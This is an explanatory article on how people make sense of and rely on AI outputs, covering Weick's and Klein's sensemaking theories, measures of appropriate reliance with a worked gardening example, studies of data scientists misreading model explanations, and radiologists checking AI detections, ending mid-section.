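# Human-AI sensemaking: how people interpret and collaborate with AI systems

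## What sensemaking is, and what it means to rely on an AI appropriately

Human-AI sensemaking is how people work out what an AI system's output means, whether it fits what they already believe, and what to do with it. The organisation theorist Karl Weick introduced the general idea of sensemaking in the late 1960s to describe what people do when events puzzle them and they need an explanation good enough to act on. Psychologists and computer scientists later developed their own versions. A separate, mostly recent line of research measures how often people follow an AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

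A gardener finds brown patches on the leaves of her tomato plants. The week has been wet and she watered anyway, so she blames soggy soil and decides to stop watering. Then she photographs a leaf with a plant-care app, which diagnoses late blight, a disease that can kill the whole row and spread to the gardens next door. She should pull the plants up tonight if the app is right, but that would waste a summer's work if the cause is only soggy soil.

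Her belief about the soil is a frame, a structure (such as a story, map, rule or diagnosis) through which a person interprets information. The patches are cues, the pieces of information she notices and uses to build or test that frame. She cannot see how the app got from a photograph to a disease, a problem researchers call opacity. If the app highlighted the part of the leaf that most influenced its output, researchers would call the highlighting an explanation, a term that covers anything a system displays to show why it gave an output, whether or not it helps. Her trust is how well she expects the app to perform, and her reliance is what she does about the plants.

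### Weick: plausible accounts, made after the fact and in company

*Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people understand in words and can use as a basis for action. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020), which looks back on five decades of work, repeats the definition that most researchers now cite: "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". Sensemaking is retrospective because people can know what they have done only after doing it. Most of the time they cope without reflecting, and deliberate sensemaking starts when something interrupts them, as the app interrupted the gardener.

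Weick's best-known case, from *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), is the Mann Gulch forest fire of August 1949 in Montana, which killed thirteen men. The crew were smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in, and they expected a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can surround and isolate by ten o'clock the next morning. The flames looked worse than that, but the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat and one of the crew was taking pictures, so the others concluded that the fire could not be very serious. Then Dodge saw that it had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the men uphill, told them to drop their tools, lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the ashes, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the burnt patch, two others escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and the rest died.

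Obeying the order would have saved the men, and they recognised it as an order, but they had no frame for understanding how lighting a fire could help them escape one. Weick concludes that organisations can be good at making decisions and still fail, because people have nothing to decide until they have some sense of what is going on. The case also shows why he treats sensemaking as social. The men barely knew each other and were strung out in a line amid smoke and deafening noise, so they could not compare impressions.

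Weick's account of the crew's movements is fairly reliable, but the thoughts he attributes to them are largely reconstruction. He took the events from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean began gathering documents only in 1976, more than twenty years after Dodge's death. The two other survivors walked the ground with Maclean in 1978. Their memories of the minutes before they reached safety matched the physical traces less well than their memories of what came afterwards.

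In a later book, Weick, in *Sensemaking in Organizations*, set out seven properties. Sensemaking is:

- grounded in identity construction
- retrospective
- enactive of sensible environments
- social
- ongoing
- focused on and by extracted cues
- driven by plausibility rather than accuracy

The third is the least obvious. It means that people partly produce the situation they are interpreting. Weick's 2020 essay borrows an example from intensive care, where doctors who predict that a very premature infant will die may withdraw life support, and the prediction then raises the chance of the death. (Kaur and colleagues later applied all seven properties to explanations of AI models.)

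People settle for a plausible account partly because, as Weick reasons, they can hardly ever tell at the moment of perceiving something whether the perception will prove accurate (reported by Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024, in *Misleading Ourselves*). The organisation scholar Sally Maitlis, in the Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, warns that the first plausible story comforts people by reducing their anxiety, and that it has to stay open to revision. Weick recommends believing and doubting at the same time. Wildland firefighters now do this by protocol. They post lookouts and keep up communication, which expresses belief in what they know about the fire, and they also mark out at least two escape routes and a safety zone in case they are wrong.

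### Klein: data and frames

In 2006, the psychologist Gary Klein, with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, introduced the Data-Frame Theory to explain how an individual makes sense of a situation. In their account, sensemaking is both fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data, and neither comes first. A few cues call up a frame, and the frame then guides what other data the person looks for and how they interpret it.

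When the app's answer conflicts with her soggy-soil frame, the gardener can respond in several ways. She can elaborate the frame, for instance by pushing a finger into the soil to find out how wet it is. She can question it, because neither the app's answer nor the patch she now notices on a plant in a dry pot fits. She can preserve it by deciding that the photograph was blurred and the pot caught some spray. Or she can replace it with blight. Replacing the frame also changes how she interprets the old data. She had taken the wet week as evidence for overwatering, but it now supports blight, which spreads in wet weather. She could also hold both frames for a while and look for a cue that distinguishes them, such as white mould on the underside of the leaf.

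Preserving a frame is often right, since stray data are common and most of them mean nothing. It becomes an error, which Klein and colleagues call frame fixation, when a person keeps one explanation regardless of new data. The smokejumpers' 10:00 fire fits this description. Prochaska and colleagues found a more recent case in rumours about American elections. In Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2020, ink from Sharpie pens bled through ballot papers, and many people online took this as evidence of a plot to void conservative votes. The ballots were designed for such pens, and the bleeding did not invalidate any of them.

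After coding roughly 1,000 tweets on ten rumours, though, Prochaska and colleagues decided that fixation on a single frame did not describe everything they saw. By 2022 some people had moved from a frame of voter fraud to one of disenfranchisement but kept the same villains. This preliminary result, from a workshop paper, complicates the theory because it shows that a person can replace a frame and keep most of what lay underneath it.

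Evidence for the data/frame account comes mainly from studies of experts at work. In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues judged that their data supported the model and that the model was useful for military purposes. Klein is one of the theory's originators, so this assessment is not independent. The theory works better as a vocabulary for describing what people did than for predicting which frame they will end up with.

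### Representations, gaps, and where the accounts differ

Computer scientists came to the subject through information overload. *Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993), by Daniel Russell, Mark Stefik, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, followed a team that had to turn a mass of material about laser printers into a training course. The team looked for a representation, in this case a set of schemas with named slots, and encoded the material in it. When material did not fit, they changed the representation and repeated the process. The paper calls this cycle a learning loop complex, and each turn is meant to reduce the effort of the eventual task. A draft from later that year, *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell and Stefik, 1993), argues that the main problem with information is making sense of it, and that retrieval is only part of that work.

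In the 1980s, the information scientist Brenda Dervin described sensemaking from the point of view of a person who is stuck. In her account, someone moving through a situation meets a gap, something they cannot make sense of with what they have, and looks for a way to bridge it. She therefore asked people in interviews what had stopped them, what questions they had at that point and what helped.

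These writers disagree about where sensemaking takes place. For Weick, it happens among people who have identities to maintain and colleagues to answer to. *Schools of sense-making*, an online overview of the field, cites Peter Hayward Jones's view that Klein focuses on the individual's mental model, and describes Pirolli and Card as focusing on information. The writers also disagree about the goal of sensemaking. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers in the computing tradition want representations that help people find information and answer questions, whereas Weick describes a process that includes redressing surprise and reaching mutual understanding.

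The difference affects the design of the gardener's app. A designer who follows Russell would make the leaf easier to check, perhaps by putting photographs of known blight next to hers. Weick would want to know what her neighbours think, and how someone who has grown tomatoes for thirty years would feel about being corrected by an app.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

None of these theories specifies what an experiment should measure, so researchers on human-AI decisions turned to an older literature on automation, especially a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to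 accept vulnerability and reliance as whether people act on the advice.

Trust and reliance do not always go together. The gardener may have little trust in the app and still follow its advice to pull up the plants, because it is dark and she has nobody else to ask. Or she may trust an app that has only ever agreed with her, so her trust has never changed what she did.

What people say about trusting and relying on an AI only partly predicts how often they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers on a questionnaire about trust and their intention to rely on an AI with how often they took its recommendation. The correlation was .425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. It is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. People who scored higher also used the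 AI's explanations somewhat more (a correlation of .26), while those who used the underlying evidence tended to score lower.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, 20 of which also collected subjective ratings, most often of confidence or trust. It concludes that such ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

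Trust still matters, and trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. In Lee and See's terms, trust that exceeds the system's capability leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. Trust has to match reliability case by case as well as overall. If the app is right about 80 plants in 100 and the gardener expects exactly that, her overall calibration is perfect, but she still doesn't know which 20 answers to doubt. She would do better if she also knew that the app does badly with blurred photographs.

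A person relies on an AI appropriately by following it when it is right, and by keeping their own answer when that answer is right and the AI is wrong. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right and the person's own answer is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own looking and checking. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, although writers often treat the two as the same thing. A gardener who studies the leaf carefully and still wrongly accepts the app's answer has over-relied without showing this bias, while one who never looks at the leaf shows it even when the app is right. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine.

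Effort also affects how much people rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against how much a correct one matters to them, so they over-rely less when the task is an email to their boss than when it is judging the sentiment of a tweet. This trade-off resembles what Russell and his co-authors call a cost structure.

People usually hope that such systems will achieve complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This standard is demanding because, when the AI is better than the person, the person can improve a great deal with its help and still do worse than the AI alone.

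### Two measures and a hundred plants

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure appropriate reliance that about half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review have since adopted. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The experimenter then computes two ratios, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

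- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person ends up with the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose the gardener judges 100 plants, blight or no blight, and then sees the app's answer for each. The numbers here are invented.

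| First answers | Plants | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener and app both right | 56 | 56 |
| Only the gardener right | 14 | 7 |
| Only the app right | 24 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 |

Alone, the gardener gets 56 + 14 = 70 plants right, and the app gets 56 + 24 = 80. With the app's advice, she switches to its answer on 18 of the 24 plants where only the app is right, so her RAIR is 75 per cent. She keeps her own answer on 7 of the 14 where only she is right, so her RSR is 50 per cent. Her final score is 56 + 18 + 7 = 81, which is complementary performance because it beats the app's score by one plant and her own by 11. The ceiling is 94, because neither she nor the app was right on the other six plants.

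For these hundred plants, the final score is always 56 + (24 × RAIR) + (14 × RSR). If the gardener always follows the app, RAIR is 100 per cent, RSR is zero and she scores 80. If she always ignores it, RAIR is zero, RSR is 100 per cent and she scores 70. She isn't telling good advice from bad in either case. In Klein's terms, she replaces her frame at every contradiction in the first case and preserves it every time in the second.

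Switching at random does no better. She and the app disagree on 38 plants, and she switched to the app's answer on 25 of them. If she had picked those 25 at random, her expected score would have been about 76.6. She got about four more right by choosing well when to switch, which required some cue beyond the app's answer. A gardener without such a cue should follow the app every time, since it is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements.

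Cruder measures miss this. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people switched, but the gardener's 25 switches could have produced any score from 67 (if she had abandoned all 14 of her good answers) to 93. Final accuracy, which 16 of the experiments reported, also hides the pattern. Another gardener who switched on 22 of the 24 and held firm on only 3 of the 14 would also score 81, but would need quite different help.

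An older way of measuring over-reliance uses only the advice and the final answer. The app was wrong about 20 plants, and the gardener's final answer was wrong for 13 of them, so this method puts her over-reliance at 65 per cent. On six of those 13, however, she had made the same mistake before she saw the app's answer. Schemmer and colleagues object that the method does not distinguish between failing to spot bad advice and having already made the same error. It also distorts under-reliance. She rejected 6 of the app's 80 correct answers, but the resulting rate of 7.5 per cent understates her under-reliance because only 24 of the 80 could have corrected her.

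Experimenters need both ratios because one can rise while the other falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show similar examples with explanations that list the features behind an output. RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher with examples than with features alone, but RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower with examples than with no explanation. Both ranges start near zero, so the direction of each difference is more certain than its size. A researcher who had computed only RAIR would have reported an improvement and missed the lower RSR.

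The ratios can be calculated only when people answer once before seeing the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Outside the laboratory, people often see an AI's answer before they have formed a view, so there is no first answer to compare. Both ratios also count all errors equally, although leaving one blighted plant in the ground may leave the gardener much worse off than pulling up a healthy one. The experiments themselves were limited too, since 20 of them tested novices and seven used a simulated AI.

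These measures also don't account for reasons. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues for cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. Every measure of this kind also needs a known correct answer, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes may not exist when people ask an AI for personal or moral advice.

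## Data scientists, model explanations and the Sensible AI proposal

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists, who build predictive models and judge whether they are fit to use, would notice problems. The researchers planted the problems themselves so that they would know the correct answers. The participants missed more than half of them, even though they knew far more about AI than most people who see its explanations.

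The team first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then built those problems into an exercise with data from the 1994 US census, in which each row describes one person. Eleven data scientists each got a notebook containing the data, a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model, along with a printed tutorial and ten questions.

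### What the tools displayed and what people missed

Six of the eleven used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which is simple enough to inspect directly. It gives each feature of a person (such as age or education) a curve of its own and adds up the values:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

The age curve shows what age contributes. The other five used SHAP, a tool for explaining models that are too complicated to read this way. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players, with the features as the players. Suppose a model's average score is 20. For one person, age alone would raise the score to 30, education alone to 50, and the two together to 70. Age adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 15. By the same method, education gets 35, and the two credits account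 for the whole 50-point rise.

Both tools ranked features for the model as a whole, plotted any single feature, and broke down the prediction for one person. The two underlying models were almost equally accurate, at about 90 per cent.

| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38, the average, in place of the real age for 10 per cent of high earners | 4 of 11 |
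| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education in two columns, which splits its importance between them | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours in bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model by looking at 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

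These counts are generous, because Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any request for more testing. The question about old data also nearly gave the answer away. On the four faults in the data itself, the participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections.

The false ages made the model's predictions spike at 38 because many of the people wrongly listed as 38 earned well. One GAM user saw the spike, admitted not knowing the reason, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the explanation showed it so clearly. A SHAP user ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and wrote "All's good!" with the highest possible confidence rating. The test was very unlikely to contradict SHAP because it used the same corrupted data.

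Both of these people noticed the cue, then preserved their frame, in Klein's sense, by treating a fault in the data as a discovery about income. The tools' reputation made this easier. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others, by contrast, made little use of the tools, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores. The eleven participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

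The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as just as reasonable and the model as just as ready for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. One respondent, looking at a correct chart, explained that widowed people probably earn more because they inherit assets.

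At most 5.6 per cent of respondents accurately described the chart axis that showed the scores, and roughly half did not understand it at all. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. They also had less confidence in the explanations (a correlation of −.17) and in the model (−.27). The paper calls these links strong, but they account for only about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation.

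Everyone in both parts of the study had an explanation tool, so neither part can show whether people would have found more faults without one.

### Seven predictions

In 2022 Kaur and colleagues proposed the Sensible AI framework. They argue that designers have worked on improving explanations when they should have been asking who reads them and under what circumstances. For example, a doctor's view of a suggested diagnosis may depend on whether another patient had similar symptoms last week, or whether the rest of the care team agrees. The framework turns each of Weick's seven properties into a prediction about AI explanations and illustrates each prediction with a short story. The stories draw on press reports and research, but Kaur and colleagues say that other causes could explain the events.

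Identity comes first. Given several explanations, people will accept the ones that support a good opinion of themselves. In the story, a social media platform removes posts by Sharon, who opposes COVID-19 vaccination, and by Avery, a doctor who writes about the vaccines' benefits and their rare side effects. Sharon's explanation lists the type of content, her earlier flagged posts, the topic and her predicted political affiliation. She focuses on the political affiliation and looks no further. Avery assumes that a graphic image was the problem, which preserves Avery's self-image as a responsible doctor. Either of them could be right based on the story alone, so a real test would have to compare what people believed with why the system removed the post.

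The prediction about social context is that the same explanation will work better in some settings than in others. Kaur and colleagues cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that relied mainly on American data and ran into trouble in Thailand. Clinics there often had no dedicated room for photographing eyes, so the quality of the pictures varied. Patients used to waiting weeks for a result could be referred the same day to a distant city, with no money set aside for the journey. These serious obstacles would have existed whether or not anyone understood an explanation, so the example is stronger evidence that context matters in general than that it changes how well an explanation works.

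Retrospection leads to the more easily tested claim that people understand a model less well if they see an explanation before they have had a chance to reflect. For example, a radiologist might check a chest X-ray for signs of COVID-19 using a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Earlier research had found that such models rely partly on markers that record how someone took the X-ray and have nothing to do with the lungs. A radiologist who first thinks about what the map should highlight is more likely to find the markers strange. An experimenter could test this by holding back the map for half of the participants.

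Enactment is the idea that people help produce the situation they are interpreting. Sensible AI uses this idea to predict that people who see an explanation of the whole model first may end up with a different understanding from people who start with a single case. Its example is PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen. Police patrol the places it picks, look harder for crime there and make arrests, which then become evidence for the next prediction. This is a good example of enactment, but it doesn't show that the order of explanations matters, because the loop would run even if nobody saw one.

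The same police officer illustrates that sensemaking is ongoing. Colleagues have praised the officer for several arrests in a predicted hot spot, and the officer's reports cite the software's explanations as justification. The next day, the officer makes another arrest but sees angry posts about it on social media before writing the report. The officer now mentions that the model is sometimes wrong, even though the explanation has not changed. Kaur and colleagues predict that an interruption changes what people take from an explanation, depending on the type and strength of the emotion it causes.

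"Sensible AI" predicts that people will understand a model differently depending on which cues, or parts of an explanation, are highlighted. For example, a marketing company uses software to score video interviews for a sales job. Candidate A smiles and seems enthusiastic, while candidate B is better qualified. The explanation includes both facts, but the hiring staff focus on the smile and choose A.

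The last prediction is that people who have a plausible explanation will not look for an accurate one. In the radiologist example, the radiologist notices that the map highlights the edges of the X-ray, near the shoulders. The patient might have been coughing and unable to keep still, which would explain the highlighting, so the radiologist moves on. The data scientists did much the same with the spike at age 38, but this does not test the prediction, because Kaur had already seen their behaviour when the framework was written.

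### A more sceptical diagnostic tool

For practical advice, Kaur and colleagues turned to high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work but have avoided catastrophe. The usual examples are air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. Weick and other researchers found that people in these organisations worry about small failures, resist simple accounts of odd events and closely watch what their systems are doing. They also train for emergencies and listen to whoever is closest to the problem, even if they are junior.

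The paper applies this to a doctor whose hospital has bought a diagnostic tool. The tool takes in the patient's symptoms, demographics and family history, suggests a diagnosis and draws a bar chart of the factors that most influenced it. The chart does not show that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the model had little training data on similar patients, or that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family.

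Kaur and colleagues offer four guidelines for improving the tool. "Seamful design" means exposing some of the complexity that designers normally hide. The tool might prompt the doctor to look at patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses, or show which changes in the symptoms would change its answer. "Inducing skepticism" could mean displaying the factors that least influenced the answer, or pointing out cases where the model has low confidence. Colleagues can also induce skepticism, since a novice's questions may make an expert reconsider.

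"Adversarial design" uses disagreement to find mistakes. Every member of the care team would review the diagnosis alone before discussing it, so that a nurse who had noticed something would not defer to the doctor. The remaining guideline, continuous monitoring and feedback, would let staff at any level report a failure. The tool would also prompt staff for a reason whenever they disregarded its diagnosis, and the reasons would inform later tests.

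Asking the doctor to explain a rejection could backfire. If accepting a diagnosis takes only one click, agreeing becomes the easier choice, and over-reliance may rise. It would be fairer to ask for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases as well. Displaying the least important factors may not make people suspicious either. In the 2020 survey, people found explanations no less reasonable when unimportant features were presented as the most important ones, though the doctor's tool would label those features correctly.

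The comparison with aircraft carriers has a weakness, because researchers chose these organisations for having avoided disaster, and unsuccessful organisations may have the same habits. Having several people review every diagnosis also takes time that a hospital may not have.

Later researchers have taken up parts of the advice. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) examines whether opening up the model is still a reasonable goal now that people use large language models, and looks for explanations in the seams of the surrounding infrastructure. *WeAudit* (2025) comes closer to adversarial design and monitoring. It presents a system that helps ordinary users investigate, discuss and report harms in AI image generators, which 45 users tested by auditing Stable Diffusion for three weeks. These users had set out to find faults, unlike a doctor, who is trying to treat a patient.

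### Learning how a model behaves

People can also understand a model by looking at what it does across many cases. In *What Did My AI Learn?* (2023), Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues describe how data scientists build a mental model of an AI system, meaning a working idea of what it has learned and where it fails. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarises this framework in four steps: people collect examples of inputs and outputs, organise them into schemas, form hypotheses and assess them.

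A data scientist studying a model that captions photographs might collect a few hundred captions and group the ones about cooking. If most of them mention a woman, the data scientist might suspect that the model tends to describe cooks as women even when they are men, and could check by giving it photographs of men at stoves. This process is close to Russell's learning loop, but with the AI's behaviour as the material.

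Cabrera's framework gives the user a more active role than the census charts did, because it makes forming a hypothesis a step in the work. One of the eleven data scientists in the 2020 study had complained that it was hard to evaluate what the tool displayed without starting from a hypothesis. The framework explains less about why a person might protect a favourite hypothesis, or accept one because the boss likes it, which are the questions that Weick's properties raise.

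Cabrera and colleagues used the framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that work with images and text. Ten data scientists used it to choose an image-captioning model while thinking aloud. The researchers found that the workflow matched how the participants thought and helped them discover and check a variety of model behaviours. But AIFinnity was built around the framework's four steps, so it is not surprising that the participants' thinking followed them. A think-aloud study of ten people also cannot show whether they chose a better model than they would have without the tool.

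The framework seems to apply well to other tools. *Set Visualizations* applies it to a method that automatically groups cases according to which models made the same prediction, so the computer does the second step and the analyst does the rest. This shows that the four steps can describe another tool, but not that people using that tool reach better conclusions.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) provide better evidence that knowing how a model behaves is useful. In a separate project, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, they gave people descriptions of how an AI tended to behave and found that these could raise the combined accuracy of the person and the AI. The descriptions helped people spot the AI's failures and led them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

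### An experiment with a control group

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the comparison that the 2020 study lacked. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners the same census data, including the false ages and duplicate education columns, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had an ordinary programming notebook with no explanation tool. Two groups had static charts from GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards made by Microsoft and Google, which let people explore how changing a person's details would change the prediction. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

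| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google dashboard | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

People with an explanation tool answered much faster and got fewer questions right. The researchers had expected the dashboards to encourage more careful thought, but they only made the task feel harder. One participant found the Google dashboard so crowded with colours, words and toggles that getting any insight from it was a burden. Seamful design could run into the same problem, because people who are given more to explore don't necessarily learn more.

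Kaur and colleagues explain the results by bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an option that is good enough. This is close to Weick's point about plausibility. They designed the answer options to detect this kind of settling. Each question had five options. Two were correct, and people could also reach one of those by a common rule of thumb. Two were wrong but plausible, either because the chart seemed to suggest them or because they matched everyday assumptions (for instance, that the model must have predicted a low income for someone who had never married). The fifth was simply wrong.

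People with tools chose a plausible option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in the group without them. The paper treats this as a sign that they were settling for a good-enough answer. But three of the five options counted as plausible and two as correct, so random choice would produce a plausible answer 60 per cent of the time and a correct one 40 per cent of the time. The groups with tools matched those rates almost exactly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people with tools understood less, but weak evidence that plausibility misled them, since many may have glanced at the charts and guessed.

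The size of the gap is also uncertain. The group without tools had the hardest task, and the researchers added hints because they worried that too many people would drop out. If less committed participants gave up more often in that group, the ones who stayed would have scored better anyway. Participants also spent some of the extra time finding and writing code, so not all of the 20 minutes was reflection.

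People without a tool could click a button for hints, and in at least one question the hint was the same explanation chart that the other groups saw immediately. They used about three of the five hints on average. The experiment therefore partly compared people who received explanations at once with people who had to request them, which gives some support to the prediction about retrospection. A cleaner test would give everyone the same materials and change only the timing.

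Experience with machine learning did not protect people from the effect, although in the 2020 survey more experienced respondents were more cautious. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. That fits the guideline about inducing scepticism, but they may have become sceptical because they understood the problem better.

The prediction about cues has more recent support. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for gender bias in an image-captioning model. One group had a basic interface, another could mask parts of an image, and a third could filter the captions. People who masked images could test the effect of particular visual details, while those who filtered captions saw broader differences in the language the model used for men and women. The interface affected what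 people noticed and how they interpreted it. *Designing for Friction* (Mohammadzadeh, 2026) describes a related tool in which each mask produces a new caption and users can arrange the results on a canvas with notes about their hypotheses.

These participants were non-experts searching for bias, and the researchers varied the tools for exploring the model, which differs somewhat from highlighting part of an explanation. Neither this study nor the 2024 experiment set out to vary people's identities, their social setting, the order of the explanations or the emotions caused by an interruption. The predictions about these four factors still rest mainly on Weick's theory and the stories.

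### Explanation as a conversation

Some researchers now argue that users and AI systems produce explanations together. Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe (2025), in *Clarity in Complexity*, developed this view from a review of 114 papers. In their account, a model becomes explainable only through repeated exchanges in which the user interprets what the AI offers and the AI refines it in response. What counts as a good explanation also depends on the user, since a regulator checking compliance needs something different from a customer wondering about a recommendation. The researchers organised earlier findings but ran no experiment to test their own claims.

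*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) similarly defines explaining as a social process in which information passes in both directions until it sufficiently meets the need for an explanation. It defines a single explanation as a "contribution to understanding". *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) adds that the conversation itself matters, including its timing, its tone and how the two sides repair misunderstandings. In a dialogue, a doctor could ask the diagnostic tool why it ignored a fever, which a bar chart does not allow.

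It is hard to decide when the need has been met. If Weick is right, people stop asking once they have a plausible answer, and a fluent chatbot can supply one quickly. The participant who accepted the spike at 38 would have stopped asking at that point. A system that adapts to what satisfies the user could make this problem worse.

A merely plausible explanation can still be useful. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) cites Weick in support of judging explanations by how well they guide action as well as by how accurately they represent the model. Kaur's group treats the same part of his theory mainly as a danger. The two positions are compatible if someone checks the results of the action. A doctor who relies on a rough explanation to treat a patient will often find out whether the treatment worked, but a data scientist who deploys a faulty income model may never hear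 about the people whose incomes it predicted wrongly.

*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) presents a prototype chatbot that answers questions using provenance, the record of how data moved through an AI system. Over several exchanges, it can narrow its answers to the parts of the record that interest the user. The paper proposes evaluating such systems on a large scale by using simulated users and having a language model judge the conversations. That would be cheap and easy to repeat, but the simulated users would need to be as likely as real ones to say that something makes sense when it doesn't.

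## Radiologists in three departments of one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists whose AI tools gave no explanations. Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, and these worked at a large American teaching hospital that the researchers call Urbanside. Over ten months, starting in January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses, including some where the radiologist had no AI. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. Many of the radiologists were teaching students, so they often explained their reasoning out loud.

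Each department had its own tool. All three tools used neural networks, and published studies of each reported results close to those of radiologists.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in slices of 5 mm and 1 mm | Mammogram of eight images | One X-ray of the hand and wrist |
| What the tool displayed | A circle around each suspected nodule | A star, triangle or plus sign on each suspicious spot | An age in years and months, with "normal" or "abnormal" |
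| How often it agreed with the radiologist | In a minority of cases | Infrequently | In about a third of cases |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigate the spot, and often change the diagnosis | Glance at the spot and dismiss it | Look at the same X-ray again and keep the first answer |

### Lung cancer

A chest radiologist searches the scan for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. A nodule looks like a small white circle, but so do hundreds of patches of normal tissue and bone. The radiologist scrolls quickly through the thicker slices, then more slowly through the thin ones. A circle that continues along a path from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that disappears abruptly may be a nodule. Judging whether a nodule was dangerous was easier than finding it, because the radiologists had fairly explicit criteria. One relaxed after seeing that a three-millimetre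 nodule had been the same size five years earlier. They worried more about missing a nodule, for instance behind a rib.

After reaching a judgment, the radiologist clicked an icon and the display jumped to the AI's first circle. When neither the radiologist nor the AI had found any nodules, the radiologist was relieved. Usually the two disagreed, most often because the tool had circled something the radiologist had not reported. The radiologists could not tell why it had circled one spot and left out another.

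They dealt with this by using what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices, which experts use to relate an AI's claim to their own knowledge. A radiologist would zoom in on the circled spot, scroll through the tissue around it, change the contrast to judge its size, shape and density, and look at the same place on older scans. Dr T, who was puzzled by three circles, checked each one, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Dr F looked into two unexpected circles and recognised normal bone protruding into view.

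The radiologists still didn't know why the tool had circled a spot, but they could find out what was there. In Klein's terms, the circle was a cue that led them to question their frame, and the scan contained enough other data to test that frame.

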